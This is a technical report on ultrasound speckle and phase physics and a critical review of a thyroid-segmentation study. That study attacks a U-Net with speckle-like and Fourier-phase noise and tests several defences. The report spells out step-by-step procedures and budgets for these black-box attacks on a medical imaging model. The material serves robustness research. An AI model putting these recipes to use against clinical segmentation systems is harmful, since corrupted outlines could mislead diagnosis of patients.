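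Segmentation networks also consist largely of filters, so they probably respond differently to the two types of noise. The size of the difference depends on what the network learned, so the arithmetic above cannot predict it.

Shrinking an image makes its speckle more like independent noise. Suppose a thyroid image shows 4 cm of depth in 802 pixels. Each pixel covers 0.05 mm, and a grain as long as one 7 MHz wavelength spans four or five pixels. After a threefold reduction, it spans one or two. Speckle that is clearly correlated on the scanner's screen may therefore be nearly independent from pixel to pixel at the network's input, at least along the beam, since grains are usually wider across it.

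Artificial speckle is commonly made with a shortcut: generating independent noise and blurring it. *A Robust Skeletonization Method for High-Density Fringe Patterns in Holographic Interferometry* does this for optical images, using a Gaussian blur matched to the measured grain size. The result has roughly the right correlation, but the steps are in the wrong order for ultrasound. In a scanner, the echoes interfere with their phases intact, and envelope detection then discards the phase. A closer imitation would therefore blur a random field that has both amplitude and phase, then calculate the envelope and compress it.

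### Multiplying the finished image by noise

*Blind Source Parameters for Performance Evaluation of Despeckling Filters* models a speckled image as the clean image multiplied by noise, so fluctuations grow with the signal. Gu and colleagues describe echo intensity the same way. This model is correct before log compression. Applying it to a finished B-mode image, which is already log-compressed, repeats the error of ImageNet-C's speckle noise.

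On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, multiplying pixel values of 0.2 and 0.6 by 1.1 raises them by 0.02 and 0.06. On a 60 dB display, those steps correspond to 1.2 dB and 3.6 dB. A real 10% rise in echo amplitude would raise both pixels by 0.8 dB, or about 0.014. Multiplying pixel values therefore exaggerates the change at both pixels, makes it three times as large at the brighter one, and leaves pixels at 0 unchanged.

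Multiplied noise can distort a segmentation test. If a nodule is darker than the tissue around it, the noise changes that tissue more than the nodule. A model might pass because the test barely changed the inside of the nodule, or fail because the bright tissue received noise that no scanner would produce. The same concern applies to the thyroid study's speckle attack and to the synthetic speckle that researchers add to training images. *Revisiting Data Augmentation for Ultrasound Images* (Tupper and Gagné, 2025) lists several versions of this synthetic speckle.

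One remedy is to undo the compression approximately, multiply by the noise, and compress again. Lee and Choi do this by assuming a range of 60 dB, and they treat the uncompressed result as a stand-in for the envelope, not a measurement of sound pressure. Adding the noise directly in decibels is equivalent and simpler. Neither method is exact, because filtering alters the speckle after compression and because the spread does grow with the signal near the bottom of the grey scale, as in Smith and Raza's model. Some despeckling methods compromise by assuming that noise grows with the square root of brightness. That would make the noise 1.7 times as large at a brightness of 0.6 as at 0.2, compared with three times as large under simple multiplication.

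Even correctly compressed noise adds to the speckle already in the image. Multiplying the image's envelope by a second, independent speckle pattern produces what Goodman calls "speckled speckle". If both patterns are Rayleigh-distributed, the standard deviation rises from 5.57 dB to 7.9 dB, making the image grainier than uniform tissue with fully developed speckle would look. A tester who wants to replace the speckle instead needs RF data, a simulation of the scan, or another scan of the patient.

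### Speckle as signal

Electronic noise changes from frame to frame, but speckle stays the same as long as the scatterers, the probe and the settings do. Averaging ten frames of a motionless view therefore reduces the electronic noise but not the speckle. When the probe moves slightly, the speckle pattern changes gradually. Prager, Gee and colleagues (2001) mention in *Speckle Detection in Ultrasound Images Using First Order Statistics* that the resulting loss of correlation between neighbouring scans can be used to estimate the distance between them.

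The position of an individual speckle grain reveals little about anatomy. *Basic concept and clinical applications of quantitative ultrasound (QUS) technologies* states that fully developed speckle has no correlation with the structure of the scatterers that cause it. The speckle's average brightness still shows how strongly the tissue scatters, and departures from the Rayleigh distribution can show how the scatterers are arranged. In *Analysis Of Ultrasound Image Texture Via Generalized Rician Statistics*, Insana, Wagner and colleagues (1986) reported laboratory measurements and early clinical results in which such statistics distinguished between normal tissues and detected abnormal ones. In research on fatty liver disease, *Multifeature analysis of an ultrasound quantitative diagnostic index* maps the mean-to-standard-deviation ratio across the liver in windows 3 mm wide.

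This information is fragile. *Ultrasound Radiomics in Pediatric Imaging* (Mezher, Elgamal and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that calculate numerical features from ultrasound images. It cites one reproducibility study in which only a minority of the features stayed stable when the machine, the outlined region or the software changed. A segmentation network that relies on texture to find a nodule's edge may be using a real difference between tissues, a peculiarity of one scanner, or both.

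Removing speckle before segmentation would also remove some adversarial noise, but it can blur the edges that a segmentation model needs. Gu and colleagues write that existing methods tend to over-smooth tissue boundaries because strong speckle and real edges both produce abrupt changes in brightness. Lee and Choi note that nobody can record a speckle-free image of living tissue, so there is no true reference for training or checking a filter. A filter must average over an area larger than a speckle grain to suppress speckle, but averaging over a much smaller area removes most independent pixel noise. A light filter could therefore make a model look robust against a standard pixel attack while letting through a perturbation with speckle-like correlation.

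Combining views from different directions, known as compounding, avoids some of this because the speckle differs between views while the anatomy stays the same. Burckhardt calculated that keeping the largest amplitude from several views reduces speckle almost as much as averaging the amplitudes. The benefit depends on how many of the amplitudes are independent, so many nearly identical views achieve little.

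Repeat scans offer a simple way to test a model's stability when speckle changes. An operator scans a nodule, moves the probe slightly and scans it again. If the probe moves far enough for different scatterers to fill each resolution cell, the second image has new speckle but nearly the same anatomy. The tester runs the model on both images and compares the masks. This requires no noise model or knowledge of the scanner's compression curve. Mezher and colleagues recommend checks of this type, including repeated acquisitions and comparisons between observers, for the texture features they review.

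A repeat scan samples ordinary variation rather than the worst case, so a model that passes could still fail under attack. The true outline may also change between the two positions. For a spherical nodule 20 mm across, moving the imaging plane from the centre to 1 mm away barely alters the cross-section, and the Dice coefficient between the two true outlines, once aligned, is 0.995. Moving it from 8 mm to 9 mm off centre shrinks the cross-section so much that the coefficient is only 0.69. The test therefore works best on planes near the middle of a nodule, ideally with a radiologist outlining both images independently to show how much of the difference is anatomical.

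## What does "phase" mean in ultrasound, and what happens when it is disturbed?

Phase is the point a wave has reached in its cycle. Ultrasound researchers use the word for three quantities, which are easy to confuse.

| Term | Which wave | Where it exists | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo phase | The oscillation of the returning sound | RF data, until envelope detection | Whether echoes reinforce or cancel each other |
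| Fourier phase | Stripe patterns that cross the whole finished image and add up to it | Any stored image | Where edges and speckle grains lie |
| Local phase | The brightness pattern around one pixel, within a band of frequencies | Software calculates it from the finished image | Whether an edge detector treats the pixel as part of a line or a step |

The thyroid study's Fourier-phase attack disturbs the Fourier phase of a finished image, which has very different effects from when uneven tissue disturbs the echo phase during an ordinary scan.

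### Echo phase and beamforming

Many systems convert each element's signal into two slower signals, called I and Q, before they combine the elements. I and Q are the horizontal and vertical parts of an arrow like the ones in the previous section, whose length is the envelope and whose angle is the echo phase. Perrot, Polichetti and colleagues (2020), in *So you think you can DAS?*, write the beamforming sum for one image point as

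IQ(point) = Σᵢ IQᵢ(τᵢ) · exp(2πi · f₀ · τᵢ)

where τᵢ is the travel time from the probe to the point and back to one element. (The i in the exponent is the imaginary unit.) The exponential restores the rotation that the conversion to I and Q removed. Without it, the arrows would point in the wrong directions even if all the delays were correct.

The B-mode image depends only on the length of the summed arrow. Rotating every arrow by the same angle before the sum therefore leaves the image unchanged, as does rotating each summed arrow by its own random angle. An echo-phase error changes the image only if it differs between elements. Doppler imaging, which measures blood flow, is an exception because it tracks how the phase of the sum shifts between frames.

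The phase differences between elements also carry information about tissue. In *IQ-JEPA*, Sode and Pinton (2026) trained a network to map the speed of sound from simulated I and Q signals, with an error of 8.7 m/s when they used all their labelled data. A segmentation model that receives only the B-mode image cannot access those differences.

### Phase aberration

Scanners usually calculate their delays for a single speed of sound, 1,540 m/s. According to *Ultrasound Matrix Imaging-Part I* (2021), the true speed varies by around 5% in soft tissue and can be as low as 1,400 m/s. Echoes therefore reach some elements earlier or later than calculated, an error called phase aberration.

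Suppose the path to one element includes a millimetre of tissue in which sound travels at 1,400 m/s. The echo reaches that element 65 nanoseconds (ns) late. At 7 MHz that delay is 0.45 of a cycle, so the echo nearly cancels an equally strong one from an element without the delay. If each echo is drawn as an arrow of length 1, the two add up to a length of 0.29 instead of 2.

The same delay causes a larger phase error at higher frequencies. *Aberration correction in diagnostic ultrasound* (Ali, Brevett and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a 25 ns delay, which is a phase error of 9 degrees at 1 MHz and 90 degrees at 10 MHz. If the phase errors across many elements follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ in radians, the summed echo from a single reflector shrinks on average to exp(−σ²/2) of its error-free amplitude. For delay errors with a standard deviation of 25 ns, that factor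 is 0.93 at 2.5 MHz but 0.55 at 7 MHz. The latter is a loss of about 5 dB from the receiving side alone, and delay errors also degrade the outgoing pulse.

Errors of this size are common. Ali and colleagues review measurements from six people's abdomens, where the root-mean-square (RMS) delay error was 17 to 32 ns and larger errors were associated with poor images of the liver. In studies of living breast tissue, average errors ranged from about 23 to 55 ns. Sending sound through the tissue to a receiver on the far side gave larger values than ordinary pulse-echo measurement, so the top of that range may overstate the problem for a normal scan. The layers over the thyroid are also usually thinner than the abdominal wall, so these figures are at best a rough guide for neck scans.

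Aberration widens the ultrasound beam and strengthens its side lobes, the weaker beams that point away from the target. In the image, edges blur, mainly sideways, and stray echoes brighten areas that should be dark, though the image as a whole gets darker. Aberration can also steer the beam off course. Some breast studies measured steering errors of 1.1 to 1.5 degrees, and an error of 1.5 degrees would displace a structure 3 cm deep by 0.8 mm.

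Echoes shift less in depth. Korta Martiartu and Jaeger (2025) derive a depth shift of about c₀Δt/2 in *On phase aberration estimation using common mid-angle speckle correlations*, where Δt is the total delay error and c₀ is the assumed sound speed. A 65 ns error moves an echo by 0.05 mm. The shift differs between images made with differently steered waves, which makes their speckle less similar.

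Aberration alters speckle by changing the phases and weights with which echoes from the scatterers in a resolution cell add up. The speckle grains move, and they get wider as the beam widens. But if each cell still contains many scatterers, the envelope still follows the Rayleigh distribution and its spread stays at 5.57 dB. Aberrated speckle therefore looks like ordinary speckle with a coarser grain, and a tester cannot imitate it by adding more noise to the image.

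A better imitation adds a delay error to each element's signal before the sum. The simplest version, called a near-field phase screen, uses one set of delays for the whole image, as if all the uneven tissue lay against the probe. Ali and colleagues note that this model leaves out changes in amplitude. It also leaves out how errors vary across the image. Still, it would let a tester state the perturbation budget in nanoseconds and compare it with measurements from patients.

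The obstacle to the phase-screen test is that it needs the signals from individual elements before the scanner sums them, and most commercial scanners do not export these. Where those signals are available, changing them in software is practical. In *Deep Task-Based Beamforming and Channel Data Augmentations for Enhanced Ultrasound Imaging*, Amar, Grubstein and colleagues (2025) add noise to them and blank out sections while training a network to form breast images.

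Simulation is the other option. Sode and Pinton simulated 79,293 scans, each with an exactly known tissue layout, in about 1,150 hours of GPU time, or 52 seconds per scan. That is fast enough for a robustness test, though a model may behave differently on simulated tissue than on patients.

### Fourier phase and the position of edges

The Fourier transform splits a finished image into stripe patterns that each span the whole image. Each pattern has a magnitude, which is its contrast, and a phase, which is the position of its stripes.

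An edge appears where many patterns line up. Take a single row of pixels with brightness

sin(x) + sin(3x)/3 + sin(5x)/5

All three waves rise through zero at x = 0, so their sum has a steep step there, with a slope of 3. If the middle wave shifts by half a cycle, its contribution changes sign and the slope falls to 1. Most of the edge disappears, even though the magnitude of each wave is unchanged.

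Oppenheim and Lim (1981), in *The Importance of Phase in Signals*, demonstrated this by swapping the phases of two pictures:

1. Calculate the magnitudes and phases of pictures A and B.
2. Combine the phases of A with the magnitudes of B, and the phases of B with the magnitudes of A.
3. Transform both combinations back into pictures.

Each result looked most like the picture that had supplied its phases. In another test, Oppenheim and Lim kept a picture's phases and set every magnitude to 1, and many features remained recognisable. When they kept the magnitudes and set every phase to zero, the picture was unrecognisable.

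They offer two informal explanations. First, moving an object changes only the phases of its transform, so phase is closely tied to location. Second, magnitudes tend to fall off at high frequencies in most pictures, so setting them all to 1 boosts fine detail, including edges, without moving it.

Oppenheim and Lim don't consider any of the available explanations conclusive, and they give counterexamples. For example, if all the phases of a picture are zero, making all its magnitudes equal produces a single bright dot, whatever the picture showed. They suggest that the effect depends on the magnitudes varying smoothly with frequency.

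In ultrasound, Fourier phase also encodes the position of every speckle grain. If an operator scans the same nodule again and the speckle pattern is different, many of the phases at middle and high frequencies should change even though the nodule's edge has hardly moved. A large change in Fourier phase therefore does not prove that the anatomy in the picture has changed.

### Local phase and edge detection

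Fourier phase belongs to a stripe pattern that crosses the whole image, so it cannot tell software whether a particular pixel lies on an edge. Local phase can. To calculate it, software first filters the image to a band of frequencies. It then compares the response E of a symmetric filter, which is strongest on lines, with the response O of an antisymmetric filter, which is strongest on steps:

- Local amplitude = √(E² + O²)
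- Local phase = the angle whose tangent is O/E, with the signs of O and E fixing the quadrant

An angle of 0 degrees indicates a bright line, and 180 degrees indicates a dark line. An angle of 90 degrees in either direction indicates a step from dark to bright or from bright to dark.

Edges in an image can run in any direction, so the monogenic signal uses two antisymmetric filters, one horizontal and one vertical. O becomes √(O₁² + O₂²), and the ratio of O₁ to O₂ gives the direction across the edge. This extends the Hilbert transform to two dimensions. Scanners can also use the Hilbert transform for envelope detection, but they apply it to the RF signal rather than the image. The shared transform may explain some of the confusion.

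Phase congruency measures how well the local phases φₙ agree across several frequency bands with amplitudes Aₙ:

PC = |Σ Aₙ · exp(iφₙ)| / Σ Aₙ

Phase congruency equals 1 where all frequency bands have the same phase. It is 1 at the step made from three sine waves, and shifting the middle wave by half a cycle lowers it to 0.57.

Local phase suits ultrasound because it depends on the shape of a brightness change, not its size. Raising the gain adds the same number of grey levels to every unclipped pixel, and a band filter removes this constant. Changing the dynamic range multiplies E and O by the same factor, so the angle stays the same. A curved grey map, however, would alter it. Speckle grains also have edges, which can be confused with the true edge. Filters much wider than a grain suppress most of these false edges but locate the true edge less precisely.

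Phase congruency measures how closely the phases of different frequency bands agree. Disturbing Fourier phase disrupts this agreement, so it should mislead an edge detector built on phase congruency. A trained segmentation network may or may not rely on a similar cue.

### What random Fourier-phase noise does to an image

Dietrich and McShannon describe their Fourier-phase attack as random phase noise, scaled by a strength e between 0.05 and 0.50, which they apply to a band of frequencies as a "complex multiplicative perturbation". More than one procedure fits that description, so the derivation below compares the main candidates for a frequency component that lies fully inside the band. The derivation is original to this report.

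The most direct reading is that the attack multiplies each component X(k) by exp(i·e·u), where u is random and uniform between −π and π. At e = 0.5, this turns the phase by up to 90 degrees, which moves a stripe pattern by up to a quarter of its wavelength. Averaging the factor over all values of u gives

m = (1/2π) ∫ exp(i·e·u) du = sin(πe) / (πe)

This is 0.996 at e = 0.05 and 0.64 at e = 0.5. The factor is the sum of its mean m and a random remainder with a mean of zero. Because the factor always has length 1, its average power is 1, of which the mean contributes m² and the remainder contributes 1 − m².

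The attack therefore keeps a weakened copy of the band and turns the rest into noise. At e = 0.05, the noise has 0.8% of the band's original power. At e = 0.5, it has 59%, and the edges keep only 64% of their contrast within the band. Phase aberration weakens the echo through the same averaging, but there the random phases belong to the elements of the probe.

The calculation so far assumes that the noise is paired. A real-valued image has components at k and −k with equal magnitudes and opposite phases, so the random phases at k and −k must also be opposite if the result is to remain a real image. Suppose the software draws them independently instead, as a and b, and keeps the real part of the result. The component at k then becomes

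Y(k) = ½ · X(k) · [exp(ia) + exp(−ib)] = X(k) · exp(i(a − b)/2) · cos((a + b)/2)

The pattern's magnitude changes by the factor |cos((a + b)/2)|. If a and b are both 60 degrees, the pattern loses half its contrast and doesn't move. If a is 60 degrees and b is −60 degrees, it moves by a sixth of a wavelength and keeps its full contrast. An attack that is supposed to disturb only phase therefore changes amplitude as well. The average factor is still m, but the noise power halves to (1 − m²)/2, so the band as a whole loses power, about 30% at e = 0.5.

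Another possible reading is that the attack leaves the original band in place and adds a copy of it with random phases, scaled by e. Each component is then multiplied by 1 + e·exp(iv), with v uniform between −π and π. The random term averages to zero, so the original band keeps its full strength on average, and the noise has e² times the band's power. Under this reading, individual magnitudes change even with paired phases. At e = 0.5, the change ranges from a 50% loss to a 50% gain.

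The table compares the results at e = 0.5. The values in the last column are calculated for a band with an original standard deviation of 20 grey levels, ignoring clipping.

| Procedure | Original band that remains (amplitude) | Total power of the band | Noise (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phases turned, paired | 64% | 100% | 15 levels |
| Phases turned, independent, real part kept | 64% | 70% | 11 levels |
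| Random copy added, paired | 100% | 125% | 10 levels |
| Random copy added, independent, real part kept | 100% | 113% | 7 levels |

At e = 0.05, the noise is below two grey levels in all four cases. At the strongest setting, turning the phases and adding a copy both add noise, but only turning the phases weakens edges. Dietrich and McShannon do not state how they recombined the band or whether they paired the phases, so two teams following their description could run attacks of quite different strength at the same e.

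These are averages, whereas the attacker tries many random draws and keeps the worst. For a broad band, this changes the amount of noise little, because a 256 × 256 image has tens of thousands of components in the band and their random contributions to the total power nearly average out. The attacker can still find a more harmful noise pattern or choose a larger e.

As a control, a tester could multiply the whole band by m without adding noise, to check how much of the damage comes from lost contrast. If Dice falls nearly as far as under the attack, the model is mostly reacting to weaker edges, and the experiment provides little evidence about sensitivity to phase.

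### Why no scanner fault looks like this

Multiplying Fourier components replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of all the pixels in the image. In ordinary blur, only nearby pixels have large weights. Independent random phases spread the weights across the whole image. If the attack turned all the phases of a 256 × 256 image at e = 0.5, with pairing, each pixel would receive roughly 0.3% of every other pixel's value, with a random sign. Bright tissue in one corner would add faint texture to a black cyst in the opposite corner.

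Aberration also changes the Fourier phases of the final picture, but it mostly spreads an echo around its original position. Because this effect is local, the changes at neighbouring frequencies are closely related. With independent phase noise they are unrelated, and no known scanner fault produces such noise. In MRI, by contrast, the scanner records Fourier components directly, so a fault can disturb them before the image is formed.

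Someone who edits a stored ultrasound file can still scramble its Fourier phases, so the attack is a valid test of robustness to deliberate tampering. Disturbing the delays of the individual transducer elements and forming the image again simulates accidental phase errors more closely.

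## What did the thyroid study find, and how much does it prove?

Dietrich and McShannon posted their thyroid study as a preprint in February 2026, and the journal *PLOS Digital Health* published a revised version dated November 2026. The study gives good evidence that noise near a nodule's edge can spoil one model's outline. It gives much weaker evidence that the noise worked because it suited ultrasound, mainly since the generic attack it was compared with changed the images far less.

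### The model and the attacker

The images came from a public Stanford collection of ultrasound video clips. It contains 17,412 frames of 192 nodules in 167 patients, all from one centre, and radiologists outlined the nodules. Dietrich and McShannon used 140 nodules for training, 21 for deciding when to stop training and 31 for testing. No patient's images appeared in more than one group.

Their model was a U-Net, a common segmentation network that shrinks the image in stages to capture context and then enlarges it to draw the mask. Training took 26 minutes, and the best version came from the fifth pass through the data. Dietrich and McShannon flipped and rotated the training images but did not vary their brightness, blur or noise. A model trained on such variation might have been harder to fool.

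They attacked only the middle frame of each test clip, so the results come from 31 images. For each image, the attacker could submit 500 altered versions, in 50 rounds of ten, and saw only the mask the model returned for each version. The attacker compared each mask with the radiologist's outline and kept the version with the lowest Dice coefficient.

A real attacker would rarely have the radiologist's outline, so the journal version calls the experiment "oracle-assisted" and suggests that an attacker could instead look for the largest change from the model's first mask. Dietrich and McShannon did not test this, so nobody knows how much of the damage would remain.

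The search also makes the p-value of each drop in Dice less informative than the size of the drop. Both ultrasound attacks lowered Dice with p < 0.001, but a search that keeps the worst of 500 versions will almost always find some drop, even if the changes are harmless on average.

### The three attacks

The speckle attack, which the study calls SSAA, works like this:

1. Take the model's mask and calculate how far each pixel lies from its edge.
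2. Give each pixel a weight w from a bell curve. The curve peaks 0 to 15 pixels from the edge and has a standard deviation of 3 to 30 pixels.
3. Draw Rayleigh noise, smooth it with a Gaussian filter (standard deviation 1.5 pixels), and rescale it so that the result, n, has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
4. Multiply the image by the weighted noise, with a strength a between 0.03 and 0.20, and trim values outside the valid range.

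The new brightness is x · (1 + a · w · n), where x is the original brightness, a is the strength, w is the weight and n is the noise value. With a strength of 0.2, a weight of 1 and a noise value of 1.5, a pixel of brightness 0.5 would rise to 0.65, or by about 38 grey levels on a 0–255 scale.

This noise resembles speckle less than its name suggests. The attack multiplies an image that is already log-compressed, and it smooths the noise over enough pixels to remove most of the Rayleigh distribution's asymmetry, reducing skewness from 0.63 to about 0.16. The result is close to smoothed Gaussian noise, and its correlation stays above 0.5 across a patch about five pixels wide. Real speckle in an image of this size may span only one or two pixels along the beam.

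The Fourier-phase attack (FDUA) disturbs the Fourier phase of stripe patterns within a frequency band. The attacker draws the band's lower limit from 5 to 38 cycles per image and its upper limit from 38 to 102. In an image 256 pixels across, one bright and one dark stripe together span about 51 pixels at the lowest of these frequencies and 2.5 pixels at the highest.

For comparison, the journal version adds SimBA, a generic attack from *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019). SimBA picks a pixel at random and raises its brightness by a fixed step. If that doesn't help the attacker, it tries lowering the brightness instead, and if neither change helps, it leaves the pixel alone. Dietrich and McShannon used a step of 0.05, about 13 grey levels, and the same limit of 500 queries.

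| Average over 31 images | Speckle attack | Fourier-phase attack | SimBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice (0.76 before the attack) | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| SSIM | 0.94 | 0.82 | above 0.99 |
| L2 norm | 5.9 | 5.0 | 0.29 |
| L-infinity norm | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

The speckle attack's effect varied widely, with Dice falling by 0.04 on one image and by 0.78 on another. The 95% confidence interval for the average drop runs from 0.22 to 0.36, so there is little doubt that the average effect on this model is large. Precision fell from 0.81 to 0.58 and recall from 0.76 to 0.52, so the model marked more healthy tissue as nodule and missed more of the nodule itself. Pixel accuracy fell only from 0.95 to 0.92 because most of each image is background.

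The Fourier-phase attack lowered average precision by 0.10, from 0.81 to 0.71, and average recall by 0.08, from 0.76 to 0.68. These averages don't support Dietrich and McShannon's conclusion that the attack mainly made the model outline too little of the nodule.

The norms show that the two ultrasound attacks spread their changes differently. The root-mean-square change over the whole image was about six grey levels for the speckle attack and five for the Fourier-phase attack, but the largest changes to any pixel were 69 and 23 levels respectively. Evenly spread noise with a typical size of five levels would peak at about 23 in an image of 65,536 pixels. A peak of 69 is possible only because the speckle attack concentrates its noise. If nearly all of that noise fell within a tenth of the image, the typical change there would be about 19 levels.

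All three attacks also exceeded the usual L-infinity limit of 8/255 (0.031), and the speckle attack reached almost nine times that limit. The results therefore cannot be compared directly with benchmark scores for photographs obtained under the usual limit.

### Equal queries, unequal changes

In the journal version, Dietrich and McShannon suggest that generic pixel changes may be much less effective than attacks designed for ultrasound. All three attacks had 500 queries, but measured by L2 norm, the speckle attack's perturbation was 20 times as large as SimBA's, and the Fourier-phase attack's was 17 times as large.

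SimBA's norm reveals how little it changed. If it alters N pixels by 0.05 each, the L2 norm is

0.05 · √N

A norm of 0.29 corresponds to (0.29 / 0.05)², or about 34, changed pixels out of 65,536. The attack would need to change 10,000 pixels to match the Fourier-phase attack's norm and nearly 14,000 to match the speckle attack's.

It could not have done so, because each retained change uses at least one query, so 500 queries allow at most 500 changes and a norm of 1.1. Guo and colleagues derive this limit and point out that a tester with few queries can choose a larger step. In their tests on photographs, they used a step of 0.2 and needed a median of 944 queries to change a classifier's decision. The thyroid study ran SimBA with a quarter of that step and about half as many queries.

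SimBA also received poorer feedback than Guo and colleagues intended. They designed it for models that return a confidence score, which usually shifts a little when one pixel changes. A mask changes only if the probability at some pixel crosses the threshold between background and nodule. Otherwise, Dice stays the same and SimBA discards the change. Each pixel takes one or two queries, so the attack must have tried at least 250 pixels per image, but it kept changes to only about 34.

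However, SimBA can still be effective when it gets feedback only from masks. *Delving into Decision-based Black-box Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Chen, Shan and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks on street photographs in which the attacker sees only the predicted label of each pixel. With 200 queries, SimBA reduced the mean IoU of PSPNet, a segmentation network, from 77.8% to 40.2%. Its step was 50 on a scale of 255 levels, about four times the step in the thyroid study. The street images also have 19 classes and many more boundaries, so a small change has more chances to alter the score. The weak result in the thyroid study could therefore come from SimBA's settings, the simpler task, or something particular to ultrasound.

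The attacks rank differently by damage per unit of change. Dice fell by 0.049 per unit of L2 norm under the speckle attack, 0.034 under SimBA and 0.022 under the Fourier-phase attack. The SimBA figure is very uncertain because Dietrich and McShannon report its effect as 0.01, which could have been rounded from anything between 0.005 and 0.015. Its drop per unit could therefore be anywhere from 0.017 to 0.053. Damage also may not grow in proportion to the norm, so these ratios cannot establish that SimBA is the better attack, but they do show that its small effect is not evidence of low efficiency.

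The comparison between the speckle and Fourier-phase attacks is fairer, since their L2 norms are similar and they had the same number of queries. The speckle attack did 2.6 times as much damage. But it also placed its noise where the model draws the outline, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the type of noise rather than its position.

### The missing controls

Three further experiments could separate the explanations.

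To test ordinary noise of equal size, the attacker would spread independent pixel noise over the whole image, with an L2 norm of 5.9, and again keep the worst of 500 versions. If Dice fell to about 0.47, neither speckle-like grain nor placement near the edge would be needed to explain the result. Reporting the average Dice over unselected versions as well would show how much damage came from the noise itself and how much from the search. For the speckle attack, the first ten versions of each image could supply that average without extra queries.

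An attacker could also add unsmoothed noise at the boundary, using the same edge weights and norm as the speckle attack. If this worked as well as the speckle attack, the noise's position would be the main cause of the effect. It would also help to test smoothed noise spread evenly over the image. By comparing all four combinations of grain (smoothed or unsmoothed) and position (at the boundary or spread evenly), a tester could measure how much each contributes.

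Nothing in the code of either ultrasound attack requires an ultrasound image, so an attacker could also run both on a U-Net that separates one object from its background in ordinary photographs. The results would be evidence of a weakness specific to ultrasound only if the attacks, at equal perturbation norms, did more harm to the ultrasound model than to a photographic model with similar accuracy on clean images.

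Published work on photographs is a partial substitute, and it gives reason to doubt the specific explanation. Chen and colleagues also tried plain random noise over the whole image, changing pixels by at most eight grey levels. After each query, the attacker kept the new noise only if the score fell. In 200 queries, PSPNet's mean IoU dropped from 77.8% to 47.2%, a relative loss of 39%. The speckle attack lowered the thyroid model's IoU from 0.65 to 0.35, a relative loss of 46%. Random noise that uses no information about the boundary or ultrasound can therefore reduce a segmentation model's accuracy by a similar amount, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

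Those figures for random noise are surprisingly large. The score for SegFormer, another network in the study, fell from 80.4% to 59.2% within ten queries, which was most of its loss. Each query could change a pixel by at most half a grey level, so no pixel could have changed by more than five levels in ten queries. Part of the drop may come from how Chen and colleagues calculate the score for their images, and another team should repeat the test before anyone relies on the exact size of the drop.

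They also found that the structure of the noise matters in photographs. Their own attack, which adds horizontal or vertical lines of noise, brought PSPNet down to 2.1% under the same limits. The most effective noise in their comparison therefore had a strong spatial pattern that was not based on how a camera or scanner works.

Smooth noise has been used for longer to attack models for photographs. *Guessing Smart* (2018) argued for searching among Perlin noise patterns, which computer graphics artists use for natural-looking textures, instead of independent pixel noise. Guo and colleagues tested a version of SimBA that changes broad waves instead of single pixels. For 98% of the waves they sampled, either adding or subtracting the wave lowered a classifier's confidence in the right answer, compared with 73% of single pixels. Smoothing may therefore help the speckle attack for a reason that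 applies to neural networks in general.

### The defences

Dietrich and McShannon tested three defences that process the image or combine several predictions without retraining the model:

- Denoising blurs the image with a Gaussian filter (standard deviation 1 pixel), then replaces each pixel with the median of the 3-by-3 block around it.
- Randomised preprocessing makes five copies of the image, resizes and blurs each by a random amount, and averages the model's predictions.
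- The stochastic ensemble also uses five copies, with random shifts, resizing, blur, noise and brightness. It gives more weight to predictions that agree with the majority.

The percentages in the table give the average share of the lost Dice that each defence recovered.

| Defence | Dice, clean images | Dice, speckle attack | Dice, Fourier-phase attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
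| Denoising | 0.76 | 0.57 (36%) | 0.67 (21%) |
| Randomised preprocessing | 0.76 | 0.55 (29%) | 0.67 (17%) |
| Stochastic ensemble | 0.76 | 0.55 (28%) | 0.66 (8%) |

All three gains were statistically significant against the speckle attack after correction for multiple tests, but none were against the Fourier-phase attack. Under the Fourier-phase attack, recall rose but precision fell, so Dice was almost unchanged.

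Denoising appears to affect clean and attacked images similarly. On clean images, it raised recall from 0.76 to 0.81 and lowered precision from 0.81 to 0.76. Under the Fourier-phase attack, it raised recall from 0.68 to 0.75 and lowered precision from 0.71 to 0.67. The study reports the rise under attack as a recovery of 88% of the lost recall, but denoising would probably have raised recall by a similar amount without any attack. The simplest explanation is that the model draws larger outlines on blurred images.

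The same problem affects the claim that the defences barely reduce accuracy on clean images. No defence lowered Dice by more than 0.0031, but HD95, the distance between outlines, rose from 33 pixels to between 37 and 41. HD95 also rose slightly or moderately in all six combinations of attack and defence, so by this measure no defence helped. These increases may partly be chance, because HD95 varied a lot between images and one fragmented nodule accounted for much of the variation on clean images. Even so, the claim relies on Dice, which hides a change in the type of error.

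### Did the defences fail against the Fourier-phase attack?

A result that misses statistical significance does not show that a defence has no effect. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common mistakes, advises readers to look at the range of effects that fit the data. For denoising against the Fourier-phase attack, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.03 Dice to a gain of 0.05. The attack had lowered Dice by 0.11, so a gain of 0.05 would recover 45% of the loss. The intervals for the other two defences extend to gains of 0.07 and 0.04. The data therefore do not rule out that all three defences recovered about 30% of the loss, roughly what they achieved against the speckle attack.

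In the journal version, Dietrich and McShannon add that the study had less than 5% power, meaning less than a 5% chance of detecting true effects as small as those it observed. They are right to call the result inconclusive, but the power figure is not an independent reason to do so. According to *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis*, power calculated from the observed effect contains the same information as the p-value.

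The study would probably have missed a denoising gain large enough to matter. If denoising truly recovered 30% of the loss, a gain of 0.033, a test with 31 images and the study's corrected significance threshold would detect it only about one time in four. This estimate uses a standard deviation of about 0.11 for the gain between images, which is implied by the reported gain of 0.015 and effect size of 0.14. It is approximate because it treats the gains as normally distributed, while the study used a rank-based test.

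A significant gain against one attack and a non-significant gain against another also don't prove that the two gains differ. *Interaction effect* describes this as a common error and recommends testing the difference directly. Denoising raised Dice by 0.10 against the speckle attack, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.15, which is probably more than it did against the Fourier-phase attack. But the speckle attack did more damage, so there was more to recover. On average, denoising recovered 36% of the damage from the speckle attack and 21% of the damage from the Fourier-phase attack, and the second figure is too uncertain to tell the two apart.

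### Can blur explain the difference?

Dietrich and McShannon suggest that smoothing removes the speckle attack's noise more easily than Fourier-phase noise because Fourier-phase noise occupies the same frequencies as normal tissue texture. They say they did not measure which image features the model uses. Readers can check the first step of the explanation with arithmetic.

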